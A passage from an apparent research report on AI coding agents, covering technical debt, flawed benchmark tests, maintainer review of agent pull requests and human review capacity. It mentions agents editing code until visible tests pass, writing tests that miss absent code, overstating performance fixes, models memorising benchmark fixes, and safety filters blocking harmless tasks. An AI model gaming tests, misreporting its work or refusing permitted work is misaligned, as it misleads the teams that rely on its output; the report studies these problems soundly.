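Real projects show similar problems, though few studies compare agents with people. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran automatic checks on the code before and after 302,600 commits by AI tools in 6,299 GitHub projects. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem, and 22.7% of the problems the researchers could trace were still in the latest version of the code. Most of the problems were minor, such as unused variables, but some would stop a program. In Firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting web pages, the agent Devin wrote a function that used an undefined value, and the maintainer fixed it 42 days later.

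The study does not include human commits, so it cannot show whether people would have introduced fewer problems. The researchers checked a sample of the reported problems by hand and found that about 14% were false alarms.

A better estimate of agents' effect comes from a study that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues cite and reanalyse. It compared open-source projects that adopted agents with similar projects that did not. Adoption led to about 18% more warnings from code checkers and 39% more complexity. These figures appear to be totals rather than rates per line, and projects also added code faster after adopting agents, so part of the rise may reflect larger projects. Growth cannot explain all of it, since the proportion of duplicated lines also rose by 14 to 15% in projects for which agents were the first AI coding tool.

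In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) followed more than 26,000 merged pull requests for 90 days and found less reason for concern. Maintainers reversed 11.5% of human changes, 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of Devin's. The rates for GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were close to the human rate. No agent's changes needed more follow-up work per changed line than people's. But the pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, and people may have given agents the easier tasks. Ninety days is also too short for much technical debt to cause trouble.

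### Why untidy code can coexist with steady success

Duplicated code, like the copied login repair, can pass every test and cause trouble only when someone has to change it. Suppose a bank asks an agent to add a new savings account, and the agent copies the interest calculation instead of calling it. If the bank later changes how it rounds interest and an agent updates only one of the two calculations, the bank will pay some customers the wrong amount. RepoReuse would not detect this harm, because agents write new functions in its tasks and never have to update both copies of an old one.

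Agents can also make up for untidy code with extra work. In Trivedi and Schmitt's experiment, they succeeded as often in the messy versions of the code as in the clean ones, but reread their edited files more. This kind of debt therefore raises the cost of running agents before it lowers their pass rate.

As the programs in SlopCodeBench grew, the pass rate on tests of core features dropped from 64.6% at the first stage to 35.5% at the last, and the cost per stage more than doubled. This does not show that the agents' earlier code caused the decline, because the later stages may simply have been harder, and SlopCodeBench did not also run them from a cleaner version of the same program. SWE-Maintain makes that comparison and finds no penalty for agent-written code that passes its earlier tests. It is the stronger evidence on whether such code makes later changes harder, though only for small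 projects and a few changes.

These results give some support to full delegation, since agents' untidy code has not yet made later tasks fail more often when the earlier behaviour is intact. Eini's concern about long-lived systems remains open, because nobody has run this comparison over years of changes to millions of lines. Maintainers may also reject untidy code that passes its tests. The clearest practical lesson is that a team should keep the tests from every earlier task and run them after each change, which favours oversight through checks.

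### Whether agents can repay debt

Agents can clear a list of specific problems. The table shows the results for the three public programs that Trivedi and Schmitt had them clean. The complexity figures measure how hard the code's branches and loops are to follow, per thousand lines.

| Program | Problems before | Problems after | Complexity before | Complexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCEL | 2,711 | 694 | 108.3 | 102.8 |
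| CKAN | 3,632 | 1,006 | 76.5 | 69.3 |
| Genie | 1,262 | 152 | 23.5 | 22.2 |

The agents removed 72% to 88% of the problems while the tests still passed, though refactoring sometimes required small changes to the tests. Complexity fell by only 5% to 9%. Splitting a long function mostly moves its logic elsewhere, and the agents declined to change a handful of the largest structures, which may well be the parts a team most wants to fix.

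In everyday use, agents fix about as many minor problems as they add. Liu and colleagues found that AI commits removed 439,817 problems of style and structure and added 432,748, a net reduction of about one per 43 commits. But the commits added about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed. Liu and colleagues suggest that fixing style and structure follows simple, repetitive patterns, while security depends on understanding the program's logic and context.

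Routine review does not seem to reduce technical debt much either. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues found that fixing every problem the reviewing agents reported left the median CodeHealth score unchanged. The agents were instructed to report only problems that the pull request introduced or exposed, so this is weak evidence about deliberate refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does. The researchers also cite earlier work in which AI tools broke code less often when refactoring files that were already healthy. If that holds for current agents, they are least reliable at refactoring the code with the most technical debt.

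None of these studies had agents reorganise a large old system and then measured whether later changes became easier. Teams can still limit the risk by comparing the old and new versions, as they would when moving code to another language. Merging duplicated code is a good first job for an agent if someone confirms that the copies were meant to behave the same way. In the bank that promised different rounding to customers of certain branches, two nearly identical interest calculations might both be correct.

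## Whether passing tests shows that a change is sound

If a team's tests caught every fault that matters, nobody would need to read a change that passed them. The argument for letting tests decide has two premises:

1. The tests check everything about the change that matters to the people who depend on the software.
2. The change passes the tests.

Anyone can confirm that a change passes the tests by running them. It is much harder to establish that passing the tests shows the change is sound, because a change can pass and still do something other than what was requested, break something that no test covers, or leave the code harder to work on.

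### What maintainers would turn down

METR examined the first premise in a study published in March 2026. Four maintainers, who have authority to accept changes into their projects, reviewed 296 pull requests that agents had written to solve SWE-bench Verified tasks. The maintainers came from three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) and did not know who or what had written the pull requests.

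The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and accepted about 68% of them. Because reviewers disagree this much about good code, METR divided each agent's acceptance rate by that figure. An agent whose changes were accepted 34% of the time would score 50%.

After scaling, agents scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automatic grader (standard error 2.7 points). Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5's METR time horizon on these tasks was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests, but about eight minutes when judged by the maintainers.

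Some of the rejected changes did not fix the reported problem, and others broke code elsewhere in the project. Those rejections count against relying on tests under any of the three views. Other changes were rejected for poor code quality, such as wordiness or disregard for the project's conventions. Supporters of full delegation can reply that quality hardly matters if agents will maintain the code. The evidence is mixed. Pan and colleagues found no penalty for building on agents' code that passed all its earlier tests, while *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) found that later changes failed more often on agents' code than on human code, often because of small differences in how it checked inputs and handled errors.

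METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of passing review. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a change after the first comments. The newest model tested, Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025. The maintainers may have recognised some of the old human fixes, which would favour people, but METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. The gap ranged from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest. One person did all the pytest reviews, so individual taste probably explains part of the difference.

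The tasks were also small. The human fixes in METR's sample changed about 17 lines on average, and the research group Epoch AI notes that an experienced engineer could complete about 90% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks in under an hour. A larger change contains more that a reviewer could object to and that the tests could miss.

### Tests that are too strict or too thin

Automatic grading can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and found serious flaws in 59.4% of those 138. In a task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the hidden tests import a function called "get_annotation". The task description never mentions that name, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails.

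The flawed tasks number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark, so an agent that knew only the descriptions should struggle to score much above 84%. But *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code quality, lists a score of 95% for Claude Fable 5. Even if all of Fable's 25 or so failures were on flawed tasks, it must have passed at least about 57 of them.

Memorisation may be part of the reason. OpenAI found that models from three companies could reproduce details of some of the original fixes. On one task, GPT-5.2 recalled roughly which version of Django, a web framework, had introduced a parameter that the hidden tests required but the task description did not. Fable may also be good at guessing the names a project would use. Unlike a memorised fix, that skill would help in a company's private code.

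OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken and withdraws its recommendation. An agent-led review, with a researcher making the final judgement, marked 200 tasks as broken. A review by software engineers, five per task, marked 249.

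Tests that are too strict, or that require something the task description omits, reject correct changes and make agents look worse than they are. Tests that check too little make agents look better by accepting incomplete or wrong changes. SWE-Bench Pro had both problems. If 30% of its tasks are broken, an agent that solved all the sound tasks and only those would score 70%. The best score was 80.3%, so at least 10% of the benchmark must be broken tasks that the agent passed.

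Thin tests are a greater concern than overly strict ones because they let faults through without warning, while a strict test delays a good change until someone investigates. Thin tests are also harder to find. OpenAI chose the 138 tasks in its first audit because its o3 model did not solve them reliably, and a search that starts from failures will mostly turn up strict tests. In the second audit, engineers named thin tests as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-led review. This difference is a reason to be cautious about letting agents decide whether a team's tests are good enough.

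### Benchmarks meant to avoid these faults

Datacurve's DeepSWE has 113 tasks that engineers wrote from scratch. Nobody published the solutions as part of the projects, which makes them harder to memorise. According to Epoch AI, each task has a hand-written grader that checks the program's behaviour and accepts any implementation that produces it. Datacurve reports that the reference solutions average 668 lines, compared with 120 in SWE-Bench Pro.

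According to VentureBeat, Datacurve found that SWE-Bench Pro's graders reject 24% of correct solutions and accept 8.5% of wrong ones, while DeepSWE's make almost no errors of either kind. Datacurve was comparing its own product with a rival's, but OpenAI also found many faulty tests when it audited SWE-Bench Pro.

DeepSWE still measures only behaviour. FrontierCode, from Devin's maker Cognition, also measures whether a maintainer would accept the change, and is the closest to a repeat of METR's study with newer models. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report that maintainers of 36 open-source projects spent more than 40 hours on each task, setting out what would block a merge. Tests check some of these criteria, and a language model judges others. A change that fails any blocking criterion scores zero.

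One task in a C++ project asked for a single function that would print all the program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the new function and printed the remaining lines directly to the same place. The output is identical, so a test of the output would pass. But if someone later changes the function to send warnings to a log file, the log will receive only the first line of that warning.

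The table combines scores from Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) and *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), and from *Beyond Passing Tests*. FrontierCode 2.0 has larger tasks and stricter criteria than the first version.

| Model | DeepSWE | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 77.9% | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 73.0% | 50.0% | 23.9% |

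The three models are within five points of one another on DeepSWE but 19 points apart on FrontierCode 2.0, which Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%. Success on behavioural tests is therefore a poor guide to how well a model meets maintainers' other standards. Cognition's own model, SWE-2, scored low on FrontierCode 2.0, which is some evidence that Cognition did not design the test to favour its products.

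The share of acceptable changes is at least as high as these scores and may be much higher, because a change that meets every blocking criterion can still lose marks for style. The maintainers also chose hard tasks. A score for human contributors would help interpret the results, since the maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human changes their projects had already merged.

Scale AI's *SWE Atlas* reports a similar gap in refactoring. Most models passed all the tests on 65 to 75% of its 70 refactoring tasks, but they met all the experts' mandatory criteria on fewer, from under 35% to 55%. Agents often copied logic into a shared module without deleting the original, and the tests did not detect the duplicates.

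### What old systems add

An old system often has few tests, and passing a few tests is weak evidence. How weak depends on how often the agent is right to begin with. If a share q of its changes are correct, and the tests pass every correct change and a share f of the wrong ones, then among the changes that pass:

share that are wrong = (1 − q)f / (q + (1 − q)f)

The table compares tests that let through 8.5% of wrong changes, Datacurve's figure for SWE-Bench Pro, with much thinner tests that let through half.

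| Share of the agent's changes that are correct | Wrong changes among those that pass, if f = 8.5% | Wrong changes among those that pass, if f = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 5% |
| 60% | 5% | 25% |
| 30% | 17% | 54% |

An agent working on a new, well-tested codebase might be near the top left of the table. An agent changing an undocumented payroll program could be near the bottom right, where more than half of the changes that pass the tests are wrong, so a pass there is much weaker evidence that the change is sound.

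Repeated attempts make it more likely that a wrong change will pass the tests. Benchmark tests are hidden from the agent, but in ordinary work the agent can see the tests and keep editing until they pass. If each wrong attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of passing, ten wrong attempts would produce at least one pass 59% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and a good agent learns from each failure, so the true figure could be much lower. A team can reduce the risk by hiding some tests from the agent and running them only at the end.

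If a full test run takes all night, a team cannot run it for every change, so it tests changes in batches. With 20 changes in a batch and a 2% chance that each one breaks something, about a third of the batches will fail (1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%). Someone must then find which change caused the failure. The agent also gets no result from the full run while it is working on the change, and may have finished several other tasks by the time one arrives.

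Some behaviour appears only in production, with real users and data. A test on a developer's computer is unlikely to reproduce the year-end load on a bank's mainframe, or a partner company's program that reads one of the bank's files. Speed is one example, and agents often claim to have improved it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) evaluated 30 performance fixes by agents that maintainers had merged. Eighteen improved performance on the main workload, while nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Nearly half of the fixes also changed what the program did with inputs that their tests didn't cover.

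Live comparisons and gradual releases can catch many of these faults, but not quickly if they arise only once a year.

### Tests written by the same agent

When a system has too few tests, developers can ask the agent to write more. Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Atlas*, used 90 tasks to measure how well agents do this. They ran each agent's tests on the working code, then removed the working part and ran them again. Useful tests should pass the first time and fail the second. The tests also had to cover every case that experts considered necessary.

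Agents often failed because they wrote tests that could not detect the missing code. In Paperless-ngx, a program for managing documents, GPT-5.4 had to test a function that processes incoming email. Its test used only messages the program had already seen, and checked that the function processed none of them and left the mailbox unchanged. A function that does nothing would pass that test. The experts' test used unread messages and checked that the function marked them as read, so it failed when the working code was missing.

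Raghavendra and colleagues found that agents test what a function should do but rarely test what it should leave unchanged. This gap is serious in legacy code, where much of a test's value is in showing that existing behaviour has not changed.

Newer models write better tests. GPT-5.4 met all the requirements on 44.4% of the tasks. By November 2026, Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* listed scores of 50.7% for GPT-6 Astra, 62.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 67.0% for Claude Fable 5.1, each with a margin of error of about six points. Fable's score would probably be higher without its safety filters, which blocked some harmless tasks. But removing the working code entirely creates an obvious fault. A test that fails when an interest calculation is missing may still pass when the calculation rounds the wrong way.

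Smaller deliberate faults check the tests more strictly. For example, a tool changes a plus to a minus or moves a limit by one, then reruns the tests. Each altered version is called a mutant, and a mutant that passes shows where the tests are weak. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) uses mutants to strengthen tests for tasks taken from real sessions with agents. It also has a second agent attempt each task blind. If the second agent's correct solution fails, the tests are probably too strict.

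FrontierCode requires an agent's new tests to fail on the old code, which proves that they detect some difference between the old code and the new. Any team could adopt this check with little effort, and many changes would not pass it. In *Merged, Not Measured*, the tests that came with merged performance fixes also passed on the unfixed code in 17 of 28 cases.

None of these checks can catch a misunderstanding built into both the code and its tests. Suppose an agent decides that the bank's missing ROUNDED keyword is a mistake, changes the program to pay 13 cents, and writes a test that checks for 13. The test fails on the old code, passes on the new code, and would catch a mutant that paid 14. But the change is still wrong if the bank's contracts require 12. The agent in the Symbolicator task made this kind of mistake.

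The tests' expected answers therefore need to come from a source other than the agent that wrote the code, such as past payments, a contract, or a person who knows the rule. A different model that sees only the request would also help, though it might share the first model's assumptions. This supports overseeing agents through checks rather than delegating fully to them, at least where the request can be read in more than one way.

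### Where a proof could help

Tests check a program on only some inputs, while a formal proof uses a chain of logical steps to show that the program meets a precise written specification on all of them. A separate program, called a proof checker, verifies every step and rejects a faulty proof, whether a person or an agent wrote it. People could then read the specification instead of the code, which would remove much of the worry about agents checking their own work.

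Some functions have so few possible inputs that a computer can test them all, without a proof. At a fixed interest rate, there are a billion possible balances up to $10 million, counted in cents, and a computer could run the old and new calculations on all of them in minutes. If the rate could also take 2,000 values, there would be two trillion combinations, and a proof might be more practical.

Proof is most promising for small pieces of code that have exact rules and serious consequences if they fail, such as an interest calculation or a check on who may approve a payment. It could also help with refactoring, by showing that the new code always gives the same result as the old. Nobody has to write a specification because the old code serves as one, but the new code would also keep the old code's faults.

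Proving that a change is correct requires a specification, which most of a legacy system lacks because so many of its rules are unwritten. A proof also depends on an accurate mathematical description of the language, and an old COBOL compiler may behave in ways that such a description leaves out. The proof covers only the code it describes, so it could not rule out a scheduler running the interest program too early.

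## Whether human review helps and can keep pace

A human reviewer can catch faults that tests miss, such as a misread request. But if people spend longer checking an agent's code than they would have spent writing it, the agent saves them no time. Reviewers also have to keep up with the agents, or finished code will wait for review.

### Whether AI saves experienced developers time

In early 2025, AI tools made one group of experienced developers slower. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR with 16 developers and 246 real tasks. The developers worked on open-source projects they had known for about five years, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each task had an equal chance of allowing or forbidding AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor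 Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the developers believed afterwards that AI had made them 20% faster. The models are now far out of date, and fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before, so the slowdown is weak evidence of how agents affect speed in December 2026. The study is more useful as evidence that developers can be wrong about whether AI saves them time.

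METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). METR considers both estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

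Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI would save 5% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two. AI would save 20% of the total time, but if the developer keeps the last two tasks out of METR's trial, METR measures a saving of only 5%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part, and developers who ran several agents at once struggled to report how long each task took. METR thinks AI probably sped these developers up by more than the trial shows.

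Surveys produce larger estimates. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents said AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR suspects these estimates are too high. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the first trial.

### More code, but less growth in finished work

Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026) studies whole companies rather than single tasks. The August 2026 version covers 718 firms and about 300 million events, such as code changes and meetings, up to March 2026. The data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams.

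The firms adopted agents at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare adopters with firms that had not yet adopted. If pull requests rose by 30% at a firm after it adopted agents, and by 7% over the same months at firms without them, Chen and Stratton would attribute the difference of 23 percentage points to agents. This estimate is valid only if pull requests would have grown at similar rates in both groups without agents. Chen and Stratton argue that they would have, because the date of adoption depends largely on how long steps such as legal and security approval take.

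*Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports results from a November revision with data up to August 2026.

| Change after a firm adopts agents | August version, 718 firms | November revision, 655 firms |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Finished pieces of work | No significant change, and at most +12% | +13.7%, of borderline significance |
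| Time from pull request to approval | Longer | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | More | +38.6% |

A finished piece of work is an entry in Jira, a task tracker, that a team has completed and released. The 12% ceiling in the August version no longer holds, but finished work still grew only about two fifths as fast as pull requests.

Several results suggest that review causes the gap. Changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and reviews took 58.5% longer. Chen and Stratton estimate that firms moved effort from writing to reviewing, with coding labour down 22.7% and review labour up 43.4%. In their model of the period to 2031, output rises by 57.8% and then levels off if reviewing keeps its current pace, but rises by 341.4% if reviewing speeds up as fast as coding.

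Adding reviewers may not be enough, because the code submitted for review also seems to have got worse. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written summary of the August version, reports that reviewers asked for nearly twice as many changes per pull request, although pull requests were no larger. Stricter rules may explain part of the increase. One engineer told Chen and Stratton that a senior colleague had to approve all AI-written code after some of it had caused outages. The study also cannot rule out other limits on output, such as how fast a firm decides what to build. An experiment that gave some teams extra reviewers would test more directly whether review limits output.

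Public projects show a similar gap. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that AI tools raised developers' coding activity by up to 180% but their software releases by only 30%. According to Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, the 180% includes agents that work unsupervised, whose effect on releases the researchers did not estimate. Without those agents, coding activity rose by 140%, which is a fairer comparison with the 30%.

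### One company with 6.5 million lines

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company has about 6.5 million lines of code, including a Ruby core that dates from 2012 and many newer services in other languages. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged. They reached the target ten months later.

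Starting to use AI raised a developer's pull requests by 44% in repositories created since 2022. In older repositories the increase was 12%, which could be due to chance. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference.

Between early 2025 and April 2026, pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the number with a human comment rose from about 39 to 65, while the number without one rose from about 61 to 245. AI reviewers filled much of the gap, as the share of pull requests they reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

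He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Those measures would not capture outages, undetected errors or code that has become harder to change.

This company's reviewers appear to have become less thorough, while those at the firms Chen and Stratton studied appear to have become more thorough. The company's target, which rewarded only merged pull requests, may explain the difference. Woodruff had expected most teams to approve changes without reading them and accepts that Chen and Stratton's data contradict this, but suspects that firms that pay for tracking software are more disciplined than most.

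### How much depends on the repository

The same agent's pull requests can stay open much longer in one repository than in another. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, studied how long agents' pull requests in popular public projects took to be merged or closed between December 2024 and July 2025. Differences between repositories accounted for about two fifths of the variation, even after Russo allowed for the size and type of each change, the agent that wrote it, and features of the repository such as its popularity, age and size.

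Wait times varied more between repositories for agents' pull requests than for people's. In a repository one standard deviation slower than average, an agent's pull request waited 2.8 times as long as usual, and a person's waited 2.2 times as long. Russo could not explain why the effect was larger for agents. Because waits vary so much between repositories, a company should be wary of using an industry average to predict its own review times, especially if its system is old and only a few people can approve changes to it.

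Reviewers in larger repositories also seem to supply more knowledge from outside the change. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) used a program to check 92,042 human comments on agents' pull requests in 2,034 repositories and found that 6.5% named existing code that the change did not touch. One reviewer, for example, pointed an agent to the project's preferred function, which was in another file.

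The odds that a comment named outside code were 1.35 times as high for each tenfold increase in the number of code files (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 1.59). At that rate, if 6.5% of comments named outside code in a repository of 300 files, 8.6% would in a repository of 3,000 files. The increase was clearest between small and medium-sized repositories. Above about 3,000 files, where many company systems would fall, the estimate was too imprecise to show a trend.

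Comments on people's pull requests followed much the same pattern. Large codebases therefore seem to make reviewers' knowledge more useful whether a person or an agent wrote the change. The program counted only comments that named a piece of code, so it would have missed a comment saying that the bank's older branches round interest differently.

### What reviewers catch

Farrag cites earlier research in which most of the defects human reviewers found concerned how easy the code was to understand and change, rather than what it did. Farrag also cites a study in which modules had more defects after release when more of their reviewers lacked experience with them. Firms seem to know this, since 82.8% of the reviews in Chen and Stratton's November data came from someone already familiar with the code. The need for familiarity also limits how fast a firm can add reviewers to an old system, because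 a new hire has to learn the system first.

AI reviewers are good at catching some faults but miss others. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes experiments on five small Python functions, each with one planted bug. The last experiment used four AI reviewers built on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how much domain knowledge a reviewer needed.

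In an earlier experiment, one function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between two known values. Claude reviewed it five times. Each time, it missed the error, raised a concern about whether the data were in order, and declared the function correct. If each review had an independent 50% chance of catching the bug, all five would miss it only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). More reviews by the same model would probably not have helped, because the code gave no sign of which method the business wanted. The experiment covered only five functions, too few to estimate how often this happens, but the bank's missing ROUNDED keyword would pose the same problem.

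*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that projects adopted 16.6% of AI reviewers' code suggestions, a significantly lower rate than for human reviewers. The AI suggestions they adopted also increased code complexity and size more than the adopted human suggestions did. A project may reject a suggestion because it is wrong, trivial or a matter of taste, so the adoption rate doesn't measure accuracy, but someone still has to consider the rejected suggestions.

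AI help can slow reviewers down. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial, run in autumn 2024, of a tool that turned reviewers' comments into suggested fixes. Reviews took longer because reviewers felt responsible for checking the suggested fix as well as the original code. The delay disappeared when the team collapsed the suggestion on the reviewer's screen and left it to the author.

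Developers nonetheless like AI review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports interviews and a survey at a large software company. According to Pipeline Mag's *AI Review Bots Didn't Shorten the Pull Request Queue, Microsoft Study Finds* (2026), another AI-written summary, the 2,590 people surveyed said AI made their reviews faster and better. Yet those who used AI for review had as much trouble keeping up with pull requests as those who did not. People with the longest queues may be the most likely to try AI review, which would hide some of its benefit. Reviewers struggle to keep up partly because some authors do not read their own agent's code. The steps developers rated most helpful all come before a reviewer opens the pull request.

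Researchers have rarely given people and AI reviewers the same faulty changes and counted what each finds, alone and together. Anthropic made this kind of comparison in a test of approval prompts, where an automatic check blocked far more dangerous commands than people did. But recognising a dangerous command takes much less knowledge of a system than reviewing a change to it. Existing evidence suggests that AI reviewers and people miss different faults. If so, using both should catch more than using either alone, as long as the human reviewer knows the system.

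### Whether people approve agents' changes too readily

Many changes by agents are merged with little visible review. Russo found that projects merged agents' pull requests within two minutes, with no recorded review or comment, about three times as often as people's. Some of those merges may be reasonable, because the developer who ran the agent may have read the code before opening the pull request. After the surge at the company that He and colleagues studied, the typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

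Reviewers also doubt how well they understand the code. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as well as human ones, and 47% said their organisations relied on agents to review code that the same agents had written. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells an AI reviewer and so has an interest in showing that human reviewers are overwhelmed.

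A silent approval is a mistake only if the change is bad, and the evidence on how often agents' changes are bad is mixed. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the benchmark solutions that passed the benchmark's tests, so careful reviewers can find plenty to object to. But Kraishan found that agents' pull requests in popular projects contained signs of security weaknesses no more often than people's. A company could measure how often its reviewers miss faults by planting harmless bugs in a few agent-written changes and counting how many the reviewers catch.

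### When a team stops understanding its own system

Even if every approved change is correct, a team can gradually lose track of how its system works. The software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey (2026) calls this cognitive debt. She also describes intent debt, which builds up when nobody records why the system does what it does. A count of reversed changes would not reveal either one. For example, agents could maintain a bank's interest program for three years without a fault, yet nobody at the bank might be able to tell a regulator why some branches round differently.

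Review used to prevent some of this by spreading knowledge through the team, which Osmani describes as an unplanned side effect. The loss is probably worst in old systems, which already depend on a few people's memories.

There is little direct evidence of the harm. He et al. cite one study in which AI assistants weakened developers' understanding and sense of ownership of the code. They also cite a controlled experiment in which later developers had no more trouble extending code written with AI help than code written without it. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) reports a survey in which agents moved the main bottleneck from writing code to debugging, understanding and maintaining it. The survey is weak evidence because the research firm Coleman Parkes ran it for Undo, which sells debugging software and profits if companies believe this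 result.

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* Most cared whether someone had explained a change, tested it and taken responsibility for it, and did not reject it merely because AI had written it. When nobody has done this for a pull request, the reviewer must reconstruct the missing reasons, extra work that the researchers call reviewability debt. A team could reduce this debt by requiring the person who ran the agent to write two or three sentences on why the change is needed and what else it might affect, and anyone who cannot write them is probably not ready to ask for a review.

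### More review, selective review or automated review

Whether a change deserves a human review depends on what the reviewer is likely to prevent. If a change that has passed its tests is wrong with probability w, the reviewer catches a wrong change with probability c, and the fault would cost L, then:

expected saving from a review = w × c × L

All the figures in the table are invented for illustration, including the assumptions that reviewers catch half of wrong changes and that a review takes half an hour, which costs $50 at $100 an hour.

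| Change | Chance it is wrong after tests | Cost of a fault | Expected saving from a $50 review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of a button | 1% | $500 | $2.50 |
| Ordinary feature in well-tested code | 5% | $2,000 | $50 |
| Interest calculation with few tests | 25% | $20,000 | $2,500 |

Reviewing the button costs more than it saves, reviewing the feature breaks even, and reviewing the interest calculation is worth 50 times its cost. If an overloaded reviewer skims the interest change and the chance of catching a fault falls from 50% to 5%, the bank loses $2,250 of the expected saving. Requiring people to review every button may therefore weaken the reviews that matter most. These figures don't include the value of what reviewers learn about the system, which would justify reading some safe changes too.

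On the current evidence, selective human review is the best of the three policies for most teams, with AI reviewers reading every change first. Careful human review of everything would be safer in principle, but few firms could find enough people who know the code. At the company studied by He et al., the number of changes with human comments rose by about two thirds but still fell far behind the growth in total changes. The record of fully automated review is somewhat encouraging, since reversals at that company grew more slowly than pull requests as a whole. But that record is least reassuring for old systems, where a serious fault can take a year to appear and AI reviewers may lack the information to recognise it.

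Better models could change this. The models used as reviewers in the planted-bug experiments are already behind the best available. A stronger model might at least flag the need to confirm which method the business wanted, but it could not find the answer if nobody had written it down. The case for automated review is therefore likely to improve fastest in well-documented code, and more slowly in systems whose rules exist only in people's memories.

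No study has yet compared the three policies in the same codebase. A large company could do so by sending a random half of its low-risk changes to human reviewers, letting AI reviewers approve the rest, and counting the faults, repair hours and outages in each group over at least a year. Engineers could also try to explain a sample of changes from each group, which would show whether those who skipped the reviews understood the system less well.

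## Which decisions still need a person

A team that reviews only some changes needs a rule for choosing them. Supporters of all three views could ask the same four questions about a change, even if they disagreed about the answers:

1. Has anyone recorded the intended behaviour where the agent can find it?
2. Would a check reveal an error before it does harm?
3. Can the team undo the change?
4. Must a named person answer for it?

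If nobody has recorded the intended behaviour, a person has to decide what it should be. If an error could do irreversible harm before any check revealed it, a person should approve the change before it takes effect. If someone must answer for the change, that person needs enough evidence to accept it, though agents can gather the evidence. If none of these conditions applies, an agent can make the change alone.

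### Five changes

The table applies the questions to five common changes in a typical large system.

| Change | Intended behaviour on record? | Error caught before harm? | Can the team undo it? | Must someone answer for it? | A person's job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a function throughout a codebase | Yes, everything should work as before | Usually, by the compiler and tests | Yes | Rarely | None, unless other repositories call the function |
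| Upgrade a library | Mostly, in tests and release notes | Often, by comparing the old and new versions | Yes, unless the new version has converted stored data | In regulated software | Read upgrades that affect login, payments or stored data |
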